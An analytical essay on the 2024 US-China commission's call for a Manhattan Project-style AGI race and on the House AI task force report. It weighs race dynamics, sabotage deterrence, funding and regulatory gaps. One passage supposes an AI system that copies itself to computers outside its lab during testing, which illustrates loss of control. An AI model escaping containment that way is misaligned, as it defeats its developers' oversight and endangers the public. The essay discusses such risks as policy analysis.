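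The second action was for the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government move its orders ahead of a company's other orders. Most military orders carry the lower rating, DO. The Pentagon reserves DX for a short list of programs it considers most urgent, including nuclear missiles. An American company that receives a rated order must usually accept it. If the company cannot deliver everything on time, it fills DX orders first, DO orders next and commercial orders last. It also passes the rating on to its suppliers, so that a shortage of one small part does not hold up the whole order.

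If a manufacturer has promised its next batch of large electrical transformers to a city utility and then receives a DX-rated order for the AGI program's data center, the utility has to wait if there are not enough for both. If a missile program also needs the transformers, the two DX orders have equal priority, and the missile program loses the advantage it had over almost every other buyer. The commission did not say which items it meant. AI companies use chips, memory, cooling equipment, power plants and fiber-optic cable, so a broad reading of "ecosystem" could affect a large part of American industry.

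The DX rating decides who is served first. It provides no money, adds no factories, and has no legal force over foreign companies. The last limit is serious for AI. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter in which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the recommendation, points out that American companies design most of the advanced chips but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes almost all of them. A DX rating could put the AGI program first among Nvidia's customers, but it could not oblige the factory in Taiwan to make more chips for Nvidia.

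### What the recommendation leaves out

The recommendation mentions "associated funding" but gives no amount, whereas Schumer's group had requested $32 billion a year for AI innovation. It names no agency to run the program, and it mentions the secretary of defense only as the official who would assign the rating. It sets no deadline for starting the program or for reaching AGI.

The Manhattan Project proposal has the largest potential consequences of the commission's ten recommendations, but it is among the least developed. Kuiken told Axios that the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch" when it came to how the contracts would work. Recommendations to Congress are often short, but others in the same list were more precise. The commissioners wanted the Department of Health and Human Services to oversee Chinese involvement in American biotechnology companies, and a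 new office with its own staff to police American investment in China. They also wanted the Director of National Intelligence to assess within 180 days whether US agencies could spot Chinese preparations for war, and they listed the stockpiles and production changes to look at.

The recommendation also sets no safety conditions. It does not require anyone to test the system, secure it against theft or show that people could control it. Saunders had warned the Senate about theft and loss of control two months earlier. The omission is more striking because the commission's definition describes something more capable than the AGI he had in mind.

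The recommendation also doesn't specify who would own the AGI. If the government paid a company to build it, the contract might give the government the model itself, a license to use it, or only paid access as a customer. With only paid access, the government would leave the company owning a system better than the sharpest human minds at every task. The word "acquiring" suggests that the commissioners wanted more than that, but they did not say so.

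The two halves of the definition do not match, which makes it unclear how anyone would know that the program had succeeded. The journalist Garrison Lovely also noticed this mismatch in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. A contractor could claim to have finished after building a system that matched ordinary people in every domain, even though that system would meet only the first half of the definition.

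### What evidence the commission offered

The chapter on emerging technologies has more than sixty pages, excluding endnotes, and more than twenty of them are about AI. It also covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. In the AI pages, the commission described Chinese chip subsidies, data centers, chatbots, censorship rules and military purchases in detail, but it did not mention AGI there or in the chapter's closing discussion of what the findings mean for the United States. Lovely searched the whole 793-page report and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending the program.

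What the commission did find about AI would not by itself lead a reader to expect an emergency program.

| Needed for AI | Position in 2024, according to the commission |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The US and its partners were ahead. China was about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. |
| Computing power | The US was ahead, though Chinese companies could rent restricted chips through cloud services. |
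| AI models | The US was ahead, by one or two years or more in some estimates. Some analysts thought two Chinese models had caught up with GPT-4 on certain measures. |
| Data | Each country had some advantages. |
| Top researchers | 57% of the top 2% worked in the US and 12% in China, compared with 65% and under 3% in 2019. |

The figures for researchers and models suggest that the lead was shrinking. The commission also argued that a country that gains a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favor, especially where being first brings a lasting advantage. This is the closest the chapter comes to arguing for a race. Helberg likewise told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

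That argument applies to AGI only if AGI is achievable soon enough to race for and China is trying to build it. The commission supported neither claim. It did not say when AGI might arrive, although it gave dates for other technologies in the same chapter. It reported that quantum sensors could be useful to the military between 2024 and 2029, that quantum computers were unlikely to break encryption before 2030, and that China wanted humanoid robots in wide use by 2027. Its discussion of AI included none of the forecasts that Bengio, Toner and Saunders gave the Senate.

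The commission's best evidence of China's aims was the Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. It also cited a 2024 initiative to spread AI through traditional industries, and Chinese military contracts for AI, mostly for self-driving vehicles, intelligence and surveillance. This evidence shows that China wanted to be powerful in AI, but not that it was trying to build a machine that outperforms people at everything. The 2017 plan set a 1 trillion yuan target for the size of China's AI industry in 2030, which Lovely considered a sign of ordinary industrial ambition.

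Helberg was more definite than the report he had approved, telling Reuters on the day of its release that "China is racing towards AGI." He did not reply when Lovely asked him for comment. The commission had access to classified briefings and puts some of what it learns from them in a secret annex, so Helberg may have known something he could not publish. But the public and most legislators' staff had only the unclassified report, which does not support his statement.

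In its discussion of AI, the commission did not credit any witness with the idea of an AGI program. It drew on a hearing about emerging technologies held on February 1, 2024, but the witnesses it cited on AI discussed narrower matters. Ngor Luong of CSET, the Georgetown center where Toner worked, described how China pays for research, and found with two colleagues that most of the government's investment funds fall short of their goals. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND warned that AI could make Chinese propaganda cheaper and more convincing. Michelle Rozo, the vice chair of a national commission on biotechnology, came closest to calling for a national effort, but she was talking about biotechnology. She said that Beijing had made the combination of AI and biology a priority for years, while Washington had not done so on the same scale. The full transcript of the hearing is a separate document,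 so someone may have raised the idea of an AGI program that day without the commission citing it.

The chapter's analysis of AI points toward measures other than the one the commission put first. The commission noted that the United States had no policy framework for the differences between open AI models, which Chinese companies can download and build on, and closed ones, which their developers can withhold. It also found that no law gave the government broad power to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips through cloud services. None of the chapter's six recommendations deals with either problem, though a separate recommendation on export controls would have set up a task force to propose new controls.

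The commission's recommendation is unusual under the four levels of commitment. It asked for preparation specific to AGI, the third level, without saying that AGI might be near, the second. Its members may well have believed that it was, since there is little reason to hurry toward something a century away, but they left Congress to infer this.

### Where the idea came from

Kuiken's account is the only direct evidence of the proposal's origin. He told Axios in February 2025 that when he "put this idea on the table", he had warned the other commissioners to assume that "at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. Shortly before the interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled American investors and officials with a model that rivaled the best American ones,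 so he had some reason to emphasize the risk of surprise.

Kuiken's reasoning helps explain why the report contains so little evidence about AGI. If the danger is that China will get ahead without anyone noticing, a lack of evidence that it is trying to build AGI is not reassuring. Blumenthal had made a similar precautionary argument in September, but for safety rules rather than a race. The weakness of Kuiken's argument is that it would justify the program whatever the intelligence agencies reported.

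Nothing on record shows that Schumer suggested or supported the proposal that Congress pay to build AGI. Kuiken, who made the proposal, had worked for Schumer and was his appointee to the commission, and Schumer had raised superintelligence at the December 2023 forum. But commissioners do not need the approval of the leaders who appoint them, and the roadmap Schumer's group released six months before the proposal shows that he wanted to study AGI before deciding on a policy.

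Another possible influence is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He considered AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible and predicted that the US government would end up running a project to build superintelligence, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. He thought it might be a joint venture between cloud companies, AI labs and the government, possibly through defense contracts. The commission's list of AI, cloud and data center companies is similar. The timing also fits, since the essay appeared after the February hearing and before October 11, the date to which the commission's report is current. The essay had politically connected readers, including Ivanka Trump, who recommended it on social media that September.

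None of this proves a connection. Kuiken did not mention the essay in his published answers to Axios, and the recommendation, like the others in the chapter, has no endnotes. The comparison with the atomic bomb was also too common by then to identify a source. Hawley had used it in May 2023, and Durbin brought up the Manhattan Project at the September 2024 hearing. The commission's own chapter mentions Project 596, which gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, as an early example of the state-led technology programs Beijing has favored since. A commissioner looking for a precedent for a government race to a decisive technology would have thought of the bomb without reading Aschenbrenner.

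## Was the case for a Manhattan Project-style AGI program sound?

The US-China commission never set out its argument for an AGI program step by step, so a reader has to assemble it from the report and from what commissioners said later. It seems to need four premises:

1. AGI is achievable soon enough to plan for.
2. The first country to reach it will gain a lasting advantage.
3. China is racing for it.
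4. American companies will not secure it for the United States without government help.

The first premise was reasonable in 2024. The second is plausible only if AI starts to improve very quickly near the end of the race. The commission did not show the third was true. The fourth looks wrong about money, although companies probably did need help with security. Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the program, because a declared race gives China a reason to attack the program and may leave less time to make AGI controllable.

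### Close enough to plan for, or close enough to race for?

In his February 2025 interview with Axios, Michael Kuiken said AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". This describes AI companies' goal but not when they would reach it. He could have cited better evidence, since Bengio, Toner and Saunders had all told the Senate that AGI might come within ten years.

That possibility is enough to justify planning. A race is harder to justify without a date, because computers age and computing gets cheaper. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Google as saying that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year, or about fifty times as much after fifteen years.

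If AGI was three years away in 2024, computers bought right away might have trained it. If it was fifteen years away, the government would have had to replace them twice before AGI was built, and a rival that waited could have bought far more computing power for the same money. Multiyear contracts would let an agency buy in stages and waste less, but it would still need some idea of when to buy.

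### Would the first country stay ahead?

Kuiken said at a hearing on the report that being the first mover on AGI "is critical", according to The Washington Times. The atomic bomb is an awkward precedent, since the United States was the only country to have it for just four years, partly because spies passed designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out two conditions for the winner of a race to superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage. AI would have to produce a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because otherwise a country that lost the race could still threaten devastating retaliation. With AGI, they note, a country might gain more from spreading the technology through its economy than from inventing it first.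 The commission's two-part definition covers both AGI and superintelligence, so the strength of the second premise depends on which one is meant.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that even superintelligence would bring world domination. They estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025, and think it could very likely steal an American model. They also expect nuclear powers to be able to protect enough of their weapons to strike back.

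The best reply is that a country whose AI systems designed their own successors, without human help, could leave its rivals far behind even if it started only months ahead, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. If two countries were six months apart and research sped up tenfold at this stage, the leader would make five years' worth of ordinary progress before the follower reached the same stage. If research only doubled in speed, the leader would make one year's worth, which the follower could more easily make up by copying or stealing.

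The commission did not discuss this mechanism in its pages on AI. Its general point about the balance of power applies to many technologies that nobody would fund an emergency program to acquire.

### Was China racing?

Garrison Lovely published his critique on the day the report came out. He compared the claim that China was racing to build AGI to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped justify a large military buildup, but later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

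Lovely also pointed to signs that Beijing wanted to manage AI's risks. China's 2017 plan called for AI laws and ethical norms, and Xi Jinping had reportedly just asked Joe Biden for more dialogue and cooperation. Lovely warned readers to be skeptical of such statements, and he did not rule out that China was racing. He criticized the commission for calling for a race without showing that China was in one.

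He also found technical mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and a description of OpenAI, a company, as a closed model. These mistakes suggest that nobody who knew much about AI checked the draft, but they have little bearing on whether its claims about China's intentions are right.

Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of a government project, wrote in the *IV. The Project* section of *Situational Awareness* that the Chinese Communist Party would probably have noticed what was happening and launched a "formidable AGI effort" by 2026 or 2027.

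Supporters of the commission can answer that a 2017 plan is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, and that a government racing in secret would be unlikely to announce it. They can also cite DeepSeek's model, which appeared within about two months of the report, and a November 2026 finding by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed close to the best available and were already widely used across the American economy. The committee also found that Beijing was using state policy and capital to spread these models abroad and increase other countries' dependence on China.

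The same committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on abilities extracted from American models. It described a strategy of winning users, which does not require reaching AGI first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise attributes the direction of Chinese AI to limits on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities, which have pushed developers to compete in other ways.

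The later evidence therefore fits the commission's view of China as a close, state-backed competitor better than it fits Jacob Helberg's statement that China was racing to AGI. Kuiken could fairly say that closeness is what matters, since a country a few months behind might take the lead unexpectedly. But a competitor that learns from American models will also move faster when those models improve, so an American program that sped up research without protecting the results could speed up China's progress too.

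### How much does AGI resemble the bomb?

In the Congressional Research Service report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, Stine (2009) tested the Manhattan Project as a model for energy research. Stine compared the atomic bomb and moon landing programs with decades of government energy research, looking at each program's funding, the threat behind it, how clear its goal was, and who would use the result. The same comparison can easily be made with AGI.

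| | Manhattan Project | Energy research | Proposed AGI program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Germany, in wartime | Insecure oil supplies and high prices | China, in peacetime |
| Goal | A nuclear bomb | Several, sometimes in conflict | AGI, with a two-part definition |
| Main user | The government | Private buyers | The government and private buyers |
| Private industry at the start | None making bombs | Established energy companies | Several labs already trying to build AGI |

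The Manhattan Project's goal was so clear that one test in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 settled whether the scientists had reached it. The Army pursued two fuels, uranium and plutonium, because production was uncertain, but both were meant to produce an atomic bomb. The commission's definition of AGI doesn't set a comparably clear endpoint.

Germany was a real threat during the war, but American scientists overestimated its atomic program. They began warning in 1939 that Germany might be building an atomic weapon, which it never came close to producing. Starting an American project out of caution may still have been right, because the scientists could not know this and the two countries were soon at war. In peacetime, Congress has more reason to ask for evidence and more time to examine it.

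Congress may also dislike how little oversight it had of the original project. According to Stine, the secretary of war discouraged members from asking questions or visiting the sites, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the project effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about it. The first estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion, about fifteen times as much.

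Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, agree that American leadership in AGI is vital but think the bomb project was too narrow to copy. They prefer the Apollo program, which they describe as an effort by the whole of society. That model better suits a technology that hospitals, schools and factories would use. But Apollo's goal of landing Americans on the moon and bringing them home was as clear as the bomb project's, so the comparison does not solve the problem of AGI's unclear goal.

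The analogy is stronger when it comes to physical bottlenecks. Making a bomb depended on separating uranium isotopes, a step so difficult and conspicuous that governments could monitor it. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* sees a similar choke point in AI and expects the military and intelligence services to get involved for that reason. Enormous computing clusters are hard to build and hide, but companies already own several of them and sell their output to the public, whereas there was no commercial bomb industry in 1942.

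### Would more money have helped?

Stine calculated that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in its peak year. Berg and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, put that share of GDP at about $122 billion in mid-2025. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives an annual growth rate of 6.2 percent before adjusting for inflation. A year's growth at that rate brings the sum to about $130 billion.

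| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, applied to 2026 | About $130 billion a year |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, forecast for 2026 | $720–740 billion |
| The same four companies, third quarter of 2026 alone | Over $210 billion |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, at its third-quarter rate | Nearly $40 billion a year |

Fitzgerald collected the four companies' spending forecasts, which add up to more than five times the Manhattan-scale sum. Some of the money goes to warehouses, ordinary cloud services and buildings outside the United States. But even if only 18 percent of it went to advanced AI, the companies would match the Manhattan Project at its peak.

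The commissioners could have seen the trend, even though they could not have known the 2026 figures. Fitzgerald's numbers imply that the same companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, already twice the Manhattan share. The field did not lack money overall when the commission made its proposal, and by 2026 an extra $130 billion a year would have raised the four companies' spending by less than a fifth.

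A government program could still have changed how the money was divided. Anthropic's spending, as reported in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, is less than a third of the Manhattan-scale sum, and each lab trains its own models. Berg and Ho estimated that putting American computing power under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much and bring larger training runs forward by about a year even without much other help.

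Epoch AI's "How Big Could an 'AI Manhattan Project' Get?" estimates that a national project spending about twice the Manhattan Project's share of GDP could train a model with 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 by the end of 2027, about two years earlier than on the current trend. The training would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. The paper cautions that test runs take time regardless of funding, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

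This is the best economic argument for a national project, but it is an argument for consolidation, which the commission's proposal did not require. The commission did not ask companies to pool their computers, and its contracts could have gone to one company or several.

Private money also has limits. Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at five large technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow that same quarter. If investors lost patience, government contracts could keep construction going. Fitzgerald still expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

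### Would China let the program finish?

If all four premises are true, China's leaders could reason that an American AGI would leave them at a permanent disadvantage, and that they should stop the program before it succeeds.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, developed this objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They predicted that a major power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project if it seemed close to giving that rival overwhelming power. The sabotage might start with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, escalate to bombing the data centers. They hoped the threat would deter both sides from an all-out race, and called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

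That September, Hendrycks and Khoja defended the idea by arguing that AI projects are easy targets. They said that data centers are too large and hot to hide underground easily, that security at most labs is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips, which depends on a few companies. Fixing these weaknesses, they argued, would take time and money away from the race.

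Wildeford and Delaney replied that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which is an obvious reason to attack. A country whose data center is destroyed can rebuild it or train the model elsewhere. China might also hesitate to strike, because American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Arnold (2025) added in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that the scheme requires each side to see the other's progress, which is harder than its designers acknowledge.

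Iskander Rehman of RAND and two colleagues argued that the threat of an attack may give a country little incentive to abandon its program. The country loses the program whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it. If the losses are the same, it may as well keep going and hope that the attack fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered part of this well. Their scheme relies on stopping a project early, so it does not need a guaranteed counterattack afterward. They conceded that "AGI" was too vague to work as a threshold, and proposed fully automated AI research as a line that countries should not cross. They expected the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough to intervene. Their answer to Rehman was weaker. They argued that a determined racer would at least have to spend heavily on defenses, which would slow it down, but this assumes that a delay would be enough.

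The critics' arguments offer the commission little support, though. If China could not tell how close an American program was, it might attack too early and start a war over a project that was years from success. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A supporter's best reply is that the United States could harden its data centers, conceal its progress and threaten massive retaliation. The commission proposed none of these defenses. Wildeford and Delaney, who mention them, call this approach risky but not obviously riskier than relying on poorly defined threats of sabotage.

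### When is it rational to race?

Katzke and Futerman see an alternative to both racing and sabotage. In their view, each country would rather that nobody raced, and would race only if it expected the other to. Made-up scores for the United States, with 4 as the best outcome, show how this works:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US holds back | 4 | 1 |
| The US races | 3 | 2 |

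Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. An agreement that each side could verify would raise *p*, which is why Katzke and Futerman recommend one.

If winning alone is worth 5 because the winner is confident of controlling its AGI, racing is better whatever China does. Much of the disagreement is about this number, and someone who expects the winner to lose control of the system will put it well below 4.

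Given these scores, the evidence about China matters because telling Congress that China is racing lowers Congress's estimate of *p* and makes racing look sensible, whether or not the claim is true. A public American program would likewise lower China's estimate of *p* for the United States and make racing look sensible to China.

The hardest part of the proposal is checking compliance. Katzke and Futerman thought inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. This looks optimistic now that companies train their most capable models in commercial data centers and sell them to the public.

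### Less time for safety, or better security?

Within a day of the recommendation, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute responded in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024) that "An AGI race is a suicide race." Katzke and Futerman also argue against a race, but without assuming that loss of control is likely. They reason that if AGI is powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state, losing control of it would endanger the country that built it, and that competition pushes each side to build AGI before the means of controlling it are ready.

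Axios asked Kuiken whether people might lose control of AGI. He said he would rather the US government had AGI than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way" that people would have to confront. His first point is a reasonable answer to who should control AGI, but it doesn't address whether people could control it at all. Randall Schriver, asked about regulation, said he would be more concerned if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead.

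*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) makes a better safety argument for government involvement than either commissioner did. It suggests that making very powerful AI safe and secure may be beyond private companies, and cites a RAND report that found that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing their models. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, asserting that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Saunders's account of weak security at OpenAI makes the general worry credible, but does not show that China had penetrated the company.

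A government program could offer counterintelligence, vetted staff and secure buildings, and could refuse to pay a contractor that failed a safety test. It would also give great power to whoever ran it. Katzke and Futerman warn that officials in control of a superintelligence could escape democratic checks, especially if they had built it in secret. A private company with the same system would pose a similar danger, and voters could not remove its chief executive.

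Whether a program would leave more or less time for safety depends on how officials used their lead. Adding the extra year that Berg and Ho expected from pooling computers to Wildeford and Delaney's six-month lead over China would put the United States eighteen months ahead. It could spend twelve of those months testing the system and learning to control it, and still finish first. If officials instead used the extra year to finish sooner, researchers would have a year less to solve the same problems. And if China stole each new model, the lead might never grow beyond six months. The commission asked for a program "dedicated to racing", which would give its managers a strong reason to finish sooner.

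## What did the House task force say about AGI, and what did it leave out?

The House task force published its report on December 17, 2024, four weeks after the USCC urged Congress to race to develop AGI. None of its 15 chapters is about AGI, and none of its 89 recommendations calls for Congress to prepare for it. Even the Senate roadmap had asked committees to define AGI and estimate its likelihood.

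The 24 members did not necessarily all think AGI was far off. Ted Lieu, the co-chair, had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The task force wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in their own fields and Congress to legislate in small steps. That approach leaves no obvious place for a technology that would affect every field and does not exist yet.

### Twenty-four members from twenty committees

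House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries set up the task force in February 2024. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it. It had twelve members from each party and produced a "consensus-driven" report, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). The members came from 20 House committees, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill*.

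The House task force had members from most of the committees that might claim AGI, so it could have recommended which of them should study it. The four senators had lacked that opportunity, and handed AGI back to "the relevant committees" without naming any.

The task force's assignment was broad enough to include AGI. Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, quote its purpose as detailing the "regulatory standards and congressional actions needed" for AI. They describe the resulting proposals as focused on the global race for leadership in AI innovation. The USCC had also written about a race, but it wanted the United States to acquire AGI specifically. A country can lead in AI innovation by selling the best medical software and tractors, even if no one ever builds AGI.

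The chapters cover:

- government use of AI, national security, and whether federal law should override state AI laws
- data privacy, civil rights, intellectual property and the authenticity of online content
- research and standards, open and closed AI systems, and energy and data centers
- education and the workforce, small business, agriculture, health care and financial services.

Several of these subjects overlap with AGI. A chapter on the workforce could cover what happens if AI can do most jobs, and a chapter on open systems could cover whether companies should publish a model that anyone could turn into a weapon. But a committee chair looking for advice on AGI would have to piece it together from recommendations written for other purposes.

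Like AGI, competition policy is a large subject that did not get its own chapter. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) records that Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty was surprised to find it in an appendix, among areas for future exploration. The task force cautioned that its report was "not the final word on AI" and that it had not fully explored many significant issues, according to Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases 'Blueprint' for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024). The lack of a chapter on AGI therefore does not show that the task force considered the subject unimportant.

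### Which agency would regulate AGI?

The task force favored "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework", according to Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. Under this framework, the agency that already oversees an industry also oversees the AI used in it. Health regulators would judge a program that reads X-rays, and banking regulators would judge one that approves loans. Each agency knows the harm a mistake can do in its field and already has legal powers over the companies involved.

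Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, where Omaar also worked, praised this approach for targeting "truly novel risks" that existing laws do not adequately address. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) said the findings closely matched the Chamber's own call for a sector-specific, risk-based approach.

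The sectoral approach works less well for AGI. Suppose a lab trains a system that can do most office work, and during testing the system copies itself to computers outside the company. No hospital or bank has used it yet, so health and banking regulators have no reason to be involved. The danger comes from the system's general abilities and the lab's failure to contain it, and arises before any sector uses it. A sectoral framework could cover this case if Congress treated the development of very capable AI as its own sector, with its own regulator. Altman proposed something similar in May 2023, when he asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

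One of the task force's own principles supports a closer look at AGI. The first on CRA's list is "Identify AI Issue Novelty", which means asking whether AI has created a new problem or only changed an old one. Fraud laws, for example, still apply when someone uses AI to commit fraud. In a passage that the Center for AI Policy singled out, the task force accepted that AI poses some "truly new" risks because it has abilities that no earlier technology had. It wrote that when an issue is recent, Congress needs to consider more thoroughly how well existing rules address it. A machine that can do most of what people do would be a clear case. Applied consistently, the principle would have led the task force to ask which existing law, if any, covers a developer that loses control of its system.

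### Harms that someone can demonstrate

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, praised the task force for putting "demonstrable harms over speculative risks" and for rejecting alarmist scenarios of "AI doom". He also liked its emphasis on better testing, because he thought current AI evaluations often relied on "vibes".

A preference for demonstrable harms keeps Congress from writing rules against dangers that never materialize. But it also gives AGI a low priority however likely AGI is, because nobody can demonstrate harm from a system that hasn't been built. This would be as true one year before AGI as fifty years before it, so Congress cannot use this standard to judge whether AGI is close.

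Better testing can partly solve this problem by giving officials evidence of a hazard before anyone is hurt, for example if a model helps a novice plan a biological attack in a laboratory test. Toner had recommended research on such tests to the Senate in September. Whether Chilson and Toner really disagree depends on whether a test result counts as a demonstrable harm, and on what a developer must do after a bad result. Chilson wanted industry to lead the testing, while Toner also wanted outside auditors.

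Chilson's praise is evidence that the task force did not sound alarmed about extinction, but it doesn't show when its members expected AI to match people. A person can reject the idea that AI will wipe out humanity and still expect AGI by 2030, as many people who work at AI companies do.

### How much time would small steps take?

The task force argued that AI was changing too fast for Congress to settle policy in one law, and that members should legislate in steps and return to the subject as the technology developed. A law written around the chatbots of 2024 could be obsolete before an agency finished writing the rules to enforce it. This argument was less defeatist than Fox News' headline, which said the task force called it "unreasonable" to expect immediate action from Congress.

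Whether small steps are fast enough depends on when AGI arrives. Each Congress lasts two years, and the next one would sit from January 2025 to January 2027. The forecasts Toner relayed to senators ranged from one year to 20. If AGI were ten years away, at least four full Congresses could legislate, see what worked and correct their mistakes. If it were three years away, Congress would have only one full term and less than nine months of the next.

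Rapid change is therefore a reason for Congress to revise its laws often, but not a reason to start slowly. A legislator who took the shorter forecasts seriously could accept the task force's whole argument about obsolete laws and still want a large first step. For instance, Congress could create an agency that could update its own technical rules, so members would not have to pass a new law each time the models improved.

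### What Obernolte and Lieu had said about AI's dangers

Obernolte knew more about AI than almost any other member. He has a master's degree in the subject and ran a video game company before entering politics. He told the New York Times in March 2023 that he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to colleagues that the chief dangers of AI would not come from evil robots with lasers in their eyes.

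The remark sensibly corrects the movies' picture of AI, but it does not address the warnings that Bengio and Russell gave the Senate four months later. They worried about a competent machine with a badly chosen goal, not an evil one. Obernolte's remark was about which dangers matter most and gave no dates, so it does not show whether he expected AGI within ten years.

Lieu, who studied computer science at Stanford, was more openly worried. In January 2023 he wrote in the New York Times that AI left unchecked and unregulated freaked him out, and he called for a federal agency to regulate it. That April he introduced a bill to prevent AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control. The bill would make sense even if AGI were fifty years away, since a simple program with a bug could start a war if it controlled the missiles. In May he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement.

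Signing was a strong step for a member of Congress, but the statement gives no date, so someone who expected AGI in 2060 could have signed it. Lieu's signature does show that at least one of the task force's two leaders thought the worst outcomes deserved attention.

Both chairs spoke before the task force existed, and either could have changed his mind by December 2024. In the following Congress, they jointly introduced a bill to act on many of the task force's recommendations. According to the Office of Ted Lieu, it covers AI standards and evaluation, research, government use of AI, support for workers and small businesses, crimes committed with AI, and education. The bill kept the emphasis on present uses, but it is poor evidence of what Lieu privately believed about AGI, because it was meant to carry out a report on which he had already compromised.

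Leader Jeffries also emphasized misuse. In the statement his office released with the report, he wanted guardrails "to prevent bad actors from exploiting this transformative technology". That covers fraud, deepfakes and terrorism, but not a system that escapes the control of a well-meaning developer.

### Who complained, and about what

Iyer and Hendrix collected fifteen reactions within three days of the report's release. At least thirteen do not mention AGI, and most of the critics among them thought the task force had done too little about harms AI was already causing.

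Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute said the report described many harms but offered few meaningful proposals to address them, and she thought it heavily favored faster adoption of AI. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wanted legislation against discriminatory systems. Radsch objected to waiting years for courts to decide whether companies could train AI on news articles without paying for them. Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organization, used a term from people who fear extinction, arguing that the "real 'x-risk'" was the lack of data privacy, which leaves people open to manipulation and surveillance.

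Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a group that promotes safe technology for children, criticized the task force's approach as "ex-post", meaning that the government would act after something had gone wrong. She wanted basic guardrails, transparency requirements and safe design early in a product's development. Of the criticisms, hers bears most directly on AGI, though she was not writing about it. Acting after a chatbot gives a teenager bad advice at least protects other teenagers, but there might be no comparable second chance if a lab lost control of an AGI.

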